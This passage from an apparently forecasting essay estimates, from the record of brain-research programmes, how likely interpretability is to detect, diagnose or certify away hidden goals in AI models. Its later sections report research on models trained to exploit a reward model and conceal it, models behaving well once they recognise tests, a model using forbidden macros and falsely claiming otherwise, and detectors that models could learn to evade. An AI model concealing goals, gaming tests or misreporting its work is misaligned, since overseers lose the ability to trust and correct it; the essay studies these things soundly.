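Nobody has measured ρ for brain programmes. A modest value of 0.2 would make the six measurement promises equivalent to three independent ones (6 ÷ 2). If the observed share stays at one in six, the formula gives (0.5 + 0.5)/(3 + 1), or 25 per cent, and the interval widens from 2–56 to 1–71 per cent. The estimate rises only because the prior, which averages 50 per cent, has more influence when there is less evidence.

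### Late promises and unfinished ones

The three interpretability claims have deadlines, so the on-time rate is the right starting point for them. That rate is 21 per cent, and it rises to 36 per cent when late results are counted. A delay ratio, the time a result took divided by the time promised for it, measures how late those results were.

The census of cell types was due five years after October 2015 but took a little over eight, so the ratio of actual to planned time is about 1.6. The mouse atlas has a ratio of only 1.2 to 1.4 when measured against NIH's later five-year schedule from 2017, depending on the starting month. Ratios should be based on the original schedule, because otherwise programmes could lower them by announcing a new one.

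The end date is just as hard to fix. For the MICrONS map, the ratio is about 1 if we count the online release as the finish, and about 1.8 if we count the main scientific paper, *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025). If the connectome is complete only once people have corrected the automatic tracing, the ratio has already passed 2 and is still rising.

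It is better to count each overdue promise's delay so far as a minimum, because an average over finished promises would leave out the longest delays. Control of 10,000 neurons has a delay ratio of at least 1.4, and the Allen Institute's survey has a ratio close to 1.5. The Human Connectome Project's first phase ended without reaching its target, so its ratio has no upper limit. When the platforms, the census and the MICrONS map are included, the median ratio for the six measurement promises is at least 1.5.

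The deadline for claim 1, the end of 2027, is 32 months after Amodei's April 2025 essay. A delay like the census's would move the result to about August 2029, when it would still be a respectable scientific achievement but the claim would have failed.

Both rates exclude promises that are not yet due, even when the result looks likely. Before March 2028, the target of recording a million neurons less invasively by that date could be scored as met but not as missed, so early scoring could only add successes. An overdue promise counts as a failure in both rates. If it is met later, only its score in the eventual rate changes.

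### How much one decision changes the rate

Each row below makes one change to the main count. The percentages are on-time estimates, with the counts in brackets.

| Change | Measurement | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% (1 of 6) | 17% (0 of 2) |
| Score the Human Brain Project by Markram's 2012 article, or leave it out | 8% (0 of 5) | 17% (0 of 2) |
| Leave out the BRAIN Initiative | 30% (1 of 4) | 17% (0 of 2) |
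| Leave out the Human Connectome Project | 25% (1 of 5) | 17% (0 of 2) |
| Leave out MICrONS or the Allen Institute | 25% (1 of 5) | 25% (0 of 1) |
| Add the 2013 Brain Activity Map article | 31% (2 of 7) | 17% (0 of 2) |
| Add Koch's bet | 21% (1 of 6) | 13% (0 of 3) |
| Use the harshest defensible scores | 7% (0 of 6) | 8% (0 of 5) |
| Use the most generous defensible scores | 56% (4 of 7) | 25% (0 of 1) |
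| Start from a megaproject prior of 10% | 16% (1 of 6) | 3% (0 of 2) |

Scoring the Human Brain Project by what Markram told the public removes the only on-time success, because the goal becomes the simulation, which the project missed, rather than the platforms it delivered on time. The estimate across all types then drops from 17 per cent (1 of 8) to 6 per cent (0 of 8). Scoring the project by its first grant agreement gives the same result as scoring it by its proposal, because the project met that deadline too. Amodei's and Ho's forecasts resemble Markram's article more than a grant agreement, which is an argument for the lower figure.

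The choice between harsh and generous scores matters more than the choice of programmes. The measurement estimate is 7 per cent with harsh scores and 56 per cent with generous ones, and much of the difference depends on whether a nearly complete map counts as a map. IARPA's summary supports the generous score for MICrONS because it describes the connections in the volume as densely mapped, but IARPA funded the map, so its assessment is not independent.

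There is some independent support for the harsh reading of the explanation promises. In April 2021, seven months after the BRAIN Initiative's milestone on learning fell due, the neuroscientist Adrienne Fairhall wrote in *In Silico* that "everyone agrees" that nobody yet understood brains well enough to explain basic functions such as memory satisfactorily (Fairhall, 2021). If so, "missed" is a fairer score for that milestone than the one it has in the main count. However, the three BRAIN explanation promises come from one plan, so counting them as separate failures would exaggerate the evidence. Treating them as one case gives 0 out of 3, for an estimated base rate of 13 per cent.

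The megaproject row uses Flyvbjerg's rough figure of a one-in-ten chance of finishing on schedule. The table makes this the mean of the prior, with the same weight as before, so 0.1 replaces 0.5 in the numerator. This hardly changes the estimate for measurement promises, but it cuts the explanation estimate from 17 to 3 per cent, although the scores are the same. A forecaster could instead use 10 per cent directly for all three claims.

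Counting only promises with a date also lowered the measurement rate, because it excluded the Allen Institute's 2006 mouse atlas and the fruit-fly connectome. Adding both would raise the share of measurement promises eventually kept from 2 of 6 to 4 of 8, and the estimate from 36 to 50 per cent. Neither can count towards the on-time rate, because neither had a deadline.

### What eight scored promises cannot show

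The counts cannot show that researchers keep measurement promises more often than explanation promises. The estimated on-time rates are 21 per cent for measurement and 17 per cent for explanation, and the intervals overlap almost completely. There are good reasons to expect a difference, such as the lack of any agreed test for understanding, but they come from the content of the programmes, not the counts.

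Two failures also cannot rule out a fairly high success rate. Under the Jeffreys prior, there is still about an 8 per cent chance that researchers would keep most explanation promises if they made many more. A forecaster would need about 60 independent promises to estimate a rate of around 20 per cent to within 10 percentage points, and governments have not funded enough large brain programmes to supply that many.

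All eight scored promises date from 2010 to 2016, so we can't tell from them whether scientists have since become better at setting deadlines. The programmes were also planned before AI systems could do much of the work. With only eight promises, differences of a few percentage points between estimates are meaningless, and the decimals in the calculations are there only so that others can repeat them.

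### Starting probabilities for the three claims

Claim 1, detecting known types of problem by the end of 2027, is closest to a measurement promise because the developer has to build an instrument and outsiders can count its successes. The claim's starting probability is 20 per cent, with a range from 5 to 55 per cent that roughly covers the harsh and generous scores.

The forecast could reasonably start in the upper half of that range, because a tool can meet claim 1 by handling six of ten problem types, whereas a promise in the brain record counted as "met" only if the programme delivered the whole result. The Human Connectome Project mapped 93 per cent of its target and was still scored only "partly met". But claim 1 allows less than three years, while every measurement promise in the main count had at least five.

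Claim 2, diagnosing problems that nobody specified, corresponds to an explanation promise. In Eyewire's *The MICrONS Explorer*, Clay Reid, one of the leaders of MICrONS, said his team wanted to know what a brain circuit does, how it is wired, and "What is the program?" When the team released its map, it had data on the first two questions, and Reid called interpreting the network "the final step". An investigator who has to find an unspecified fault in an AI model needs at least part of an answer to the third. The starting probability is 12 per cent, from the count of 0 out of 3 with one case per programme. The range runs from 3 per cent, the estimate with the megaproject prior, to 55 per cent, the top of the interval for that count.

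No brain programme promised anything like the certificate in claim 3, so its probability has to be estimated in two steps. A method good enough for claim 3 would probably also be good enough for claim 2, so the first step is the 12 per cent for claim 2. The second is the chance that a method that finds most problems can be improved until it misses none. Researchers got at least partway on five of the six measurement promises and fully kept one of those five on time, which is the nearest evidence for this chance. One out of five gives 25 per cent, and 12 per cent × 25 per cent is 3 per cent.

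| Claim | Closest record | Starting probability | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect most known types of problem by 31 December 2027 | Measurement, 1 of 6 | 20% | 5–55% |
| 2. Diagnose problems nobody specified by 30 April 2035 | Explanation, 0 of 3 | 12% | 3–55% |
| 3. Certify that a model has no hidden goal by 31 December 2035 | Explanation, then completion (1 of 5) | 3% | 1–25% |

The top of the range for claim 3 combines the top of claim 2's range with the eventual completion rate of 2 out of 5, which the formula converts to 42 per cent. Even this range may be too narrow, because the second step relies on the record of maps and surveys, and a developer looking for hidden goals cannot see how much is missing, as the researchers on those projects could.

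## Adjusting for the differences between brains and AI models

The starting probabilities of 20, 12 and 3 per cent are based on the assumption that an AI model is about as hard to understand as a brain. An AI model is far easier to study in some ways and harder in others. A difference should change a forecast only if it removes an obstacle that held back the brain programmes or adds one they never faced.

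We can express the size of each adjustment as a likelihood ratio. Suppose 60 per cent of the teams that kept a certain kind of promise had complete access to the system they studied, compared with 20 per cent of the teams that broke one. The ratio for complete access would be 3. As in the brain-scan example, the forecaster multiplies the starting odds by the ratio. Claim 1 starts at 20 per cent, which is odds of 0.25 (0.2 ÷ 0.8). Multiplying by 3 gives odds of 0.75, or a probability of 43 per cent (0.75 ÷ 1.75).

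Nobody can count those shares, because no brain programme had complete access to a brain. The ratios have to come from judgements about why the programmes failed. Forecasters also need to avoid counting one advantage twice. For example, the ability to record every neuron overlaps heavily with the ability to record as often as you like, so giving each a ratio of 3 would raise claim 1 too far, to 69 per cent.

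### Complete access to the model

Olah wrote *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* in 2021, mainly about image-recognition networks, and admitted he knew little about neuroscience. Even so, the brain programmes ran into most of the obstacles he listed.

The million-neuron recording of a mouse's cortex lasted nine minutes and left out the inhibitory cells. The MICrONS map lacks most of the information that determines how strong each connection is. Biologists have had the worm's wiring diagram since 1986 and still cannot fully explain the worm, partly because the diagram also lacks this information. A researcher studying an artificial network, by contrast, can record every neuron's response to millions of inputs and read the sign and size of every weight.

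This helps most with claim 1, because building a detector takes many labelled recordings. For the other two claims, it is only a start. Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares the weights to a compiled program, the version that a machine runs. A compiled program contains every instruction, but usually none of the names and comments that explained to the programmers what each part was for.

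Living neurons also respond differently to the same stimulus at different times. About a third of the neurons in the Allen Institute's survey of mice did not respond reliably to any of the visual stimuli. An artificial neuron gives practically the same value each time it receives the same input, provided the researcher fixes any random numbers the model uses. But the tools for studying the model are less repeatable than the model itself. Barez and colleagues list instability across seeds as a failure mode of sparse autoencoders, meaning that two autoencoders with different random starting values can find different features in the same model.

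Researchers in the BRAIN Initiative missed their target of controlling 10,000 neurons independently, but in an artificial network a researcher can set any number of neurons to any values. Olah gives examples in which researchers stopped an image generator from drawing trees, or made a game-playing agent blind to one enemy while leaving its other skills intact. In another case, researchers rebuilt a large part of a network from scratch and spliced it into the model. This is a demanding test of an explanation, because a replacement based on a wrong one should work badly. For claims 1 and 2, such interventions let researchers check whether a suspected mechanism really drives the behaviour.

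No two mice have the same neurons, and neuroscientists lose access to a neuron when the probe comes out or the animal dies. Olah and his colleagues all know that unit 4c:447 in the image-recognition network InceptionV1 detects cars, and they can build on one another's work. This advantage is smaller for the three claims, because most developers of frontier models keep the weights private and outsiders usually have to study other models. The brain programmes were more open. The MICrONS team, for example, put its reconstruction online four years before publishing the main papers.

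The advantage Olah saw in having fewer distinct neurons to study has also shrunk. Because InceptionV1 uses the same weights at every position in an image, he counts only about 1,000 distinct neurons in its early layers, compared with about 150 million neurons in the first visual area of the human cortex. A small team can examine 1,000 neurons one by one. Language models also use the same weights at every position in a text, but Amodei thinks that even a small one may contain a billion concepts, far too many for people to inspect.

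### A microprocessor with nothing hidden

Access matters this much only if a lack of it was what held neuroscientists back. Jonas and Kording (2017) tested that assumption in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* by treating the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and Commodore 64, as if it were an unfamiliar brain. Engineers understand this chip completely.

Another team had already stripped the casing from some of these chips, photographed the silicon under a microscope and worked out how the 3,510 transistors, or electronic switches, were connected. This perfect connectome was good enough to build a simulator that runs old video games and gives the state of every transistor at every step, about 1.5 gigabytes per second. Jonas and Kording used three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours". They counted a transistor switching from off to on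 as a neuron firing.

Jonas and Kording also knew what a good explanation would look like. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out with parts such as adders, and stores the results in small memories called registers. An electrical engineering student can describe how transistors form logic gates and how gates form an adder. They then applied standard neuroscience methods to the chip to see whether any would lead them to that description.

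| Method | Result | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several "types" of transistor | The chip has one physical type |
| Disabling one transistor at a time | 1,565 made no difference, 1,560 stopped all three games and 186 stopped just one | No transistor is specific to a game |
| Comparing activity with the picture | Some transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the latest pixel | The examples shown are not directly related to brightness |
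| Averaging activity over an area | Rhythms much like those in brain recordings | The rhythms are a by-product |
| Testing whether one area's past activity predicts another's | Some real influences between parts of the chip | The method missed others |
| Reducing all the activity to six patterns | Some patterns followed the chip's clock and its signal for reading or writing memory | Both signals are real, but they don't explain how the chip processes information |

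A neuroscientist who found 186 cells that an animal needed for one behaviour but not for two others might well publish a paper about them. Jonas and Kording call the equivalent finding on the chip "grossly misleading" because the transistors carry out simple operations that any program can use.

The method in the last row, non-negative matrix factorisation, is the closest to current interpretability research. Barez and colleagues discuss it as an alternative to sparse autoencoders. Both methods rebuild a system's activity as a sum of patterns whose strengths are never negative. On the chip, factorisation found real variables but didn't reveal the algorithm that used them. Similarly, a researcher might find a feature that is active whenever a model deceives someone and still not know how the model comes to deceive. Finding the feature could be enough for claim 1, but much of what claim 2 requires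 would remain to be done.

### What the study does and does not imply

Jonas and Kording concluded that unlimited data are "in no way sufficient" for understanding a brain, and that current methods may fall short however much data there are. Jonas's *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation* describes the goal as highlighting "some of the deficiencies" that arise when researchers apply these methods to large data sets. An article in *Communications of the ACM* gave the conclusion as "we are far from duplicating the brain with electronics", but Jonas and Kording had not studied that question.

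"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" does not conclude that access is useless. The study relied on a simulator that could not have been built without the chip's wiring diagram. The paper argues that neuroscientists would not manage to understand a chip with their current approaches, not that they are incapable of it. It warns against generalising from processors to brains, and names several things that would have helped, including experiments that isolate one computation and a theory of what to look for.

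AI researchers can write inputs that call for a particular skill, such as adding two numbers, and vary one detail at a time. Jonas and Kording only let each game start up, and counted a transistor as necessary if the chip failed to draw the first frame without it. Their experiment therefore shows that complete access with fairly crude tests does not produce an explanation, and the result might have been less bleak with better tests.

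Neuroscientists also questioned whether a chip is a fair stand-in for a brain. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out that the chip's designers did not assign transistors to particular programs, so searching for a Donkey Kong transistor may not be a reasonable test.

*Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, a neuroscientist's essay on large language models (LLMs), takes this objection further. Engineers design a computer in separate layers. Transistor designers and video game designers don't need to understand each other's work, so there is little reason for a transistor's activity to match anything in a game. Brains and trained networks have no such separation. Learning adjusts their low-level parts according to how well the whole system performs, and those parts end up reflecting things in the outside world. This would explain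 why researchers find face-selective areas in brains and car detectors in networks.

The essay offers this as a guess, which is plausible, but its conclusion is still mixed. Researchers can find internal variables that track what is happening, and can sometimes change behaviour by changing them, but can "surely not" explain a result as crisply as an engineer explains how turning a key starts a car. The essay predicts the same answer for brains and language models. On that view, the methods are good enough for claim 1 but well short of claim 3.

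Trained networks have their own complication. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that complete data often fit several incompatible explanations equally well, because a network can contain several pathways that are each enough to produce the same behaviour. If a researcher removes one pathway, another may compensate, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the first did nothing. This ambiguity hardly matters for a detector that sorts models correctly, but it is a serious problem for a developer who wants to show that a hidden goal is absent, since an explanation without such a goal might fit the data as well as one with it.

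### Known answers

Jonas and Kording's most constructive proposal was to test methods on systems that people already understand. *Predictive coding and stochastic resonance as fundamental principles of auditory perception* (2022) recommends the same approach for tinnitus. Neuroscientists can rarely do this with a living brain. Companies that sold lie-detecting scans had to rely on volunteers who hid a ring or a watch, and nobody knew how well the results applied to real suspects.

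AI developers can plant goals in hundreds of models, vary how well each goal is hidden, and learn within weeks that a method doesn't work. The brain programmes often needed years to learn as much, and some had no agreed test. Planted goals help claim 1 directly, because they supply the labelled examples. They also give investigators practice for claim 2. They help claim 3 less, because a method can find every planted goal and still miss one that arose naturally. Lindsay similarly warns that researchers who choose convenient test data end up with methods that find only the simple mechanisms they already expected.

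Developers can also build models in which there is nothing to find. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran an analysis that was standard at the time. The analysis, which did not correct for the number of tests, linked points in the salmon's brain to the emotions in the pictures. With a 5 per cent threshold, 1,000 tests on pure noise will produce about 50 false findings.

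Interpretability methods can also find apparent structure in a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a test in which a language model was given random weights and its activity was recorded on 300 sentences from film reviews. A simple probe could still sort the positive reviews from the negative ones with some success, probably because even random weights give each word its own pattern of activity. The probe can pick up the words even though the model has learned nothing about approval. The remedy is to run every analysis on a randomised copy as well and check whether the trained model gives a stronger result. Neuroscientists cannot make a mouse with randomly connected neurons, so AI researchers have an advantage here if they use this check.

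### Automated research

Labour was one of the brain programmes' biggest constraints, especially for proofreading wiring maps. Interpretability researchers can give more of this kind of work to AI agents.

OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents completed 46 per cent of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help in October, up from 23 per cent in March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports a rise from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. The mix of tasks changed over the period, so part of the increase may come from staff choosing better tasks to delegate. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives estimated success rates of 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished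 models.

As a rough calculation, if agents did 46 per cent of a project's work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, the project would take 54 per cent of the original time, making it about 1.9 times as fast. The real figure could be lower, because 46 per cent is the success rate on tasks that staff chose to delegate, and agents take time too. It could also be higher if agents let researchers attempt work they would otherwise have skipped.

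A speed-up of that size would have been enough to finish the BRAIN Initiative's census of cell types on time, since it took about 1.6 times as long as planned. If every measurement promise that was kept late had been kept on time, the estimated on-time rate would have risen from 21 per cent to the eventual rate of 36 per cent, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 2. The on-time rate for explanation promises would not have risen, because researchers have not kept either of the two scorable ones, even with the extra years.

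Optimists expect automation to do more than speed up the work. *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP*, a response to a funder's call for research proposals, argues that there is a very good chance we can automate the actual steps a person takes to understand a network, cheaply enough for the largest models. If so, a billion concepts need not be an obstacle.

Checking results could become the new bottleneck. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model in October 2026 and withdrew three manuscripts a day later after finding a sign error. Mathematicians can agree on what counts as an error in a proof, but interpretability researchers have no comparable standard for deciding whether an agent's explanation of a circuit is right. OpenAI's researchers also criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop".

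Agents also help developers build the next model. The evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. METR did not run a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR considered most informative. If interpretability research and model development both go twice as fast, interpretability researchers will finish each study sooner but have twice as many new models to study.

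### Where AI models are harder than brains

The visual cortex of a mouse works much as it did when MICrONS began in 2016, and biologists can still use the worm's wiring diagram from 1986. Developers replace AI models within months, and features found in one model may not survive a change to it. OpenAI's researchers told the company that its coding agent had helped generate key insights for the pretraining of GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a vast body of text. Barez and colleagues warn that the interpretability gap, the distance between what models can do and what researchers understand about them, may widen as models grow. Rapid replacement is worst for claim 3, because a developer might certify a model only after it has gone out of use. It does less harm to claim 1 if a team can rebuild its detectors automatically.

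Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. The brain programmes did not have this problem with mice, but researchers testing lie-detecting scans did, because volunteers could learn to defeat the scans. Claims 2 and 3 are the most vulnerable to this problem because their tests include goals that nobody has named in advance, and some of the models tested for claim 3 will have been trained in evasion.

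Developers adjust a model's weights many times, and any further training may alter the pattern of activity that a detector relies on. Training against the detector can also teach a model to evade it, as Bengio and colleagues warned. All three claims rule out training against the testers' tools, so this second problem could still arise in ordinary use even though the test excludes it.

Finally, researchers have no agreed theory of what a goal looks like inside a network. It could be a single direction in the model's activity, or a tendency spread over thousands of circuits with no common part. Brain researchers also lacked a theory of thought, so the base rate already includes some of this difficulty, and counting it again in full would be a mistake. But the Allen Institute could test Hubel and Wiesel's theory of vision, and Jonas and Kording wrote that they could have searched the microprocessor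 they studied for adders if they had known it had them. A developer who wants to certify that a model has no hidden goal would have to know every form such a goal could take.

### An optimist's and a sceptic's ratios

The table gives ratios for two imaginary forecasters, the sceptic's first and the optimist's second. It groups all the benefits of access in one row to avoid counting them more than once.

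| Difference | Claim 1 | Claim 2 | Claim 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete access | 1.5 / 2.5 | 1 / 2.5 | 1 / 2 |
| Planted goals and randomised copies | 1.5 / 2 | 1.5 / 2 | 1 / 1.5 |
| Automated research | 1 / 2 | 1 / 2 | 1 / 2 |
| Replacement, test behaviour, further training and missing theory | 0.5 / 0.8 | 0.4 / 0.6 | 0.3 / 0.5 |
| All together | 1.1 / 8 | 0.6 / 6 | 0.3 / 3 |

The brain record suggests an upper limit for the first row. Three of the six measurement promises were partly met. If complete access had turned all three into successes on time, the estimated success rate would have risen from 21 to 64 per cent, a 6.6-fold increase in the odds. That is too high for claim 1, because it treats having all the data as equivalent to having a working detector. The optimist therefore uses 2.5 for claim 1, and also for claim 2 because they think trained networks are easier to read than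 chips. The sceptic thinks the microprocessor study shows that access alone explains nothing, and so gives access no weight for claims 2 and 3.

The optimist and the sceptic agree more closely about planted goals. The sceptic accepts that known answers are useful for the first two claims, but doubts that anything can be learned from them about natural goals that are well hidden. On automated research, the optimist takes the ratio of 2 from the late promises and applies it to the later claims, because those claims leave years for agents to improve. The sceptic replies that faster research also means models are replaced sooner, and that agents cannot make a developer submit to an outside test by the end of 2027.

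| Claim | Starting probability | Sceptic | Optimist | Middle ratio | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect most known types of problem by 31 December 2027 | 20% | 22% | 67% | 3.0 | 43% |
| 2. Diagnose problems nobody specified by 30 April 2035 | 12% | 8% | 45% | 1.9 | 21% |
| 3. Certify that a model has no hidden goal by 31 December 2035 | 3% | 1% | 8% | 0.95 | 3% |

The middle ratio is the square root of the product of the optimist's and sceptic's ratios. An ordinary average would favour the optimist, since ratios of 4 and ¼ average more than 2 even though they cancel out when multiplied.

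Even the sceptic's final estimate for claim 1 is slightly above the starting probability, so the case for raising that forecast is fairly strong. The size of the increase is much less certain. Applying the middle ratio to the starting range for claim 1 (5 to 55 per cent) gives a range of 14 to 79 per cent, which is wider than the gap between the optimist's and the sceptic's estimates. Most of the uncertainty therefore still comes from having so few brain promises to count.

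For claim 3, the advantages and disadvantages almost cancel out. The starting probability was based on a 25 per cent chance that a method good enough for claim 2 could be improved until it missed nothing. The adjusted figures imply a chance of about 14 per cent, because complete access and planted goals help researchers find things, but a certificate also depends on knowing what they could have missed.

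## Updating on interpretability's results so far

The adjusted forecasts of 43, 21 and 3 per cent already allow for the main advantages of studying an AI model instead of a brain (complete access, planted goals and automated research). A new result should change these forecasts only if the tools did better or worse than a forecaster who knew about those advantages would have expected, not merely because researchers used one of them.

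### Looking for a planted goal

In the best-known hidden-goal audit, from March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit the reward model, the program that grades a model's answers during training. They first trained it on documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that reward models supposedly share, such as favouring recipes with chocolate and penalising advice to see a doctor. Then they trained it to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal why.

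Four teams investigated the model without knowing its aim. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three identified its aim. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model, and failed. This doesn't show how much interpretability helped, because the fourth team lacked the training data as well as the weights. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) states that success at this task depended crucially on access to the training data.

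Later in 2025 Trenton Bricken and colleagues gave the same task to AI agents. The agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but they failed with one whose training data left out the invented documents. The autoencoder may therefore have helped mostly by letting the agents search for incriminating text. Such a search would be of little use for finding a fault that arose naturally, because the data responsible might be extremely rare, or no particular data might be responsible.

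In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Fraser-Taliente's team tried again with a tool that turns a model's internal activity into English. They trained the tool only on general text and did not let the agents search the model's training data. The team reports that agents with the tool found the aim in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts, while agents without it succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time, even when they had other interpretability tools.

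That is at least a fourfold improvement, but claim 2 requires 45 correct diagnoses out of 50, and a 12 to 15 per cent success rate would give six to eight. Investigators could run the agent many times, and 20 independent attempts at 12 per cent each would include at least one success about 92 per cent of the time (1 − 0.88²⁰). But somebody would have to pick the right report out of the 20, and repeated runs of the same agent tend to fail for the same reasons.

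The agents also had help that a real investigator would lack. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the activity just before the model's midpoint, where earlier researchers had located a feature for reward-model bias. When they trained the tool on a layer two-thirds of the way through, its output often mentioned individual quirks but not the aim behind them. Every attempt was on a model with a planted goal, so the success rates do not measure how often the agents would wrongly report a planted goal in a model without one.

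### Putting a model's activity into words

The tool is called a natural language autoencoder. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, except that a passage of English takes the place of the list of feature strengths. One copy of the model receives the activity *h* and writes a description of it. A second copy receives only the description and produces an estimate *ĥ* of the original activity. Training adjusts both copies to make the average squared distance between *h* and *ĥ* as small as possible. The researchers report the result as

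share of variation recovered = 1 − (average of |*h* − *ĥ*|²) / (average of |*h* − *h̄*|²),

where *h̄* is the average activity. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is a perfect copy. The finished tools scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so the descriptions failed to capture 20 to 40 per cent of the variation.

This training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true, or even readable, so the two copies could develop a code in which ordinary-looking words carry hidden information. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente's team paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French before passing them to the second copy. The score fell only slightly, which is good evidence that the ordinary meaning of the words carries most of the information.

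False statements are a bigger problem. One description mentioned the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text the model was processing. Researchers can catch such errors by checking the text. The researchers found that general statements about the text's theme were more reliable than names or quotations, and that true statements were more likely to recur when they ran the tool on neighbouring words. They also deleted statements one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true statements worsened it more on average, but the results were too noisy to show whether any particular statement was true.

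None of these checks can confirm a statement about what the model was computing, so researchers have to test it another way. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", they edited the description of its activity to refer to a mouse, converted the change back into activity and added it to the model. The model dropped "rabbit" about half the time. An early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker well before it replied. This led the researchers to training examples in which somebody had translated the question into English but not the answer.

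The Russian case is more relevant to claim 2 than the planted goal, because nobody put the fault there on purpose. But the symptom was obvious, and the researchers only had to find its cause. A model with a dangerous aim might show no symptom for them to start from.

In a third case, the researchers asked the model to do a sum with a calculator rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. Some descriptions of its activity referred to deception, but only at the point where it gave the answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the mismatch and had not planned to deceive, so searching the descriptions for the word "deception" would have raised a false alarm. A second interpretability method supported their account of where the 491 came from.

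*A global workspace in language models* (Anthropic, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, another way to put a model's internal activity into words. A Jacobian is a table of how much a small change in each number at one stage of a calculation changes each number at a later stage. Researchers average these tables over many positions in many texts, then use the average to translate activity in the middle of a model into the words it would favour. They get a short, changing list of words that the model has not written, which name concepts it is apparently using.

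The average gives every position equal weight, although some contribute mostly noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that sorts the activity into clusters, calculates a separate table for each and largely discards the clusters that give poor results. It also filters out spurious words. The new version was better at finding the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, so the original, published three months earlier, had missed some of them.

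Dehaene and Naccache, two outside neuroscientists who helped develop the global workspace theory of consciousness, examined this work unusually early. They sent Anthropic questions while the research was still under way, and Anthropic changed its report partly in response. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace* (2026), they found several close similarities between the model and the human workspace, discussed the limits of the comparison and proposed further tests. Because the test of global workspace theory on 256 people had mixed results, a similarity to the human workspace is weak evidence about whether a model feels anything. The similarity also has no direct bearing on the three claims.

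### Models that react to being tested

Anthropic used a simpler method on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0 per cent. The model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's activity on a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in that activity associated with being tested. When they subtracted that direction as the model ran, the measured rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent.

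Without this intervention, Anthropic could have concluded from a flawed test that the model was safe. The 8 per cent figure is uncertain, though, because changing a model's activity can cause bad behaviour as well as uncover it. Google DeepMind's researchers say that telling these apart is a core difficulty of such experiments. Anthropic's team also described its correction as partial, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

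In 2026 Fraser-Taliente's team looked for the same reaction in Opus 4.6. They chose 50 random points in each response, generated a description at each point, and flagged the response if any description referred to a test. On a test of destructive coding they flagged 16 per cent of responses, although the model never wrote that it suspected anything. The figure was 26 per cent on a popular benchmark of programming problems and under 1 per cent on real conversations.

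Flagging a response when just one of its 50 descriptions mentions a test makes false alarms more likely. If one description in 1,000 wrongly mentioned a test, about 5 per cent of responses would be flagged (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). The team flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, or 4 per cent, and took that as a rough estimate of background noise. The share of flagged responses exceeded 5 per cent in ten of the 16 tests, and in seven of those the model never mentioned being tested.

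The tool can also miss test awareness that the model states outright. In a scenario where the model could blackmail an engineer, the model stated its suspicion of a test more often than the tool detected it, probably because the 50 random points usually fell elsewhere in a long response. The researchers recommend using the measure only to compare one test with another. That seems right, so the tool is not yet the kind of detector that claim 1 needs.

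It did find one example of what such a detector should catch. A training task prohibited Claude Mythos Preview from using macros, which are small programs that automate steps. The model used one anyway and added a line to its code stating that it hadn't. Descriptions of its activity referred to misleading a grader, but its written reasoning didn't mention this.

### Detectors and their false alarms

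Deception probes come closer to the format of claim 1. In February 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, trained probes on an open model with 70 billion weights. With the cut-off set to wrongly flag 1 per cent of ordinary conversations unrelated to deception, the probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of the deceptive responses in their tests.

Claim 1 allows a tool to miss two of 20 faulty versions and wrongly flag one of 20 clean ones, so these error rates would be good enough for one problem type. But ordinary conversations are an easy comparison, and the probe might flag honest answers about fraud, or a story with a lying narrator, far more often. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues judged that the probes were not yet a robust defence. Google DeepMind's team points out that a detector could do very well on a benchmark by catching explicit thoughts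 such as "I should lie now" and still miss strategic deception.

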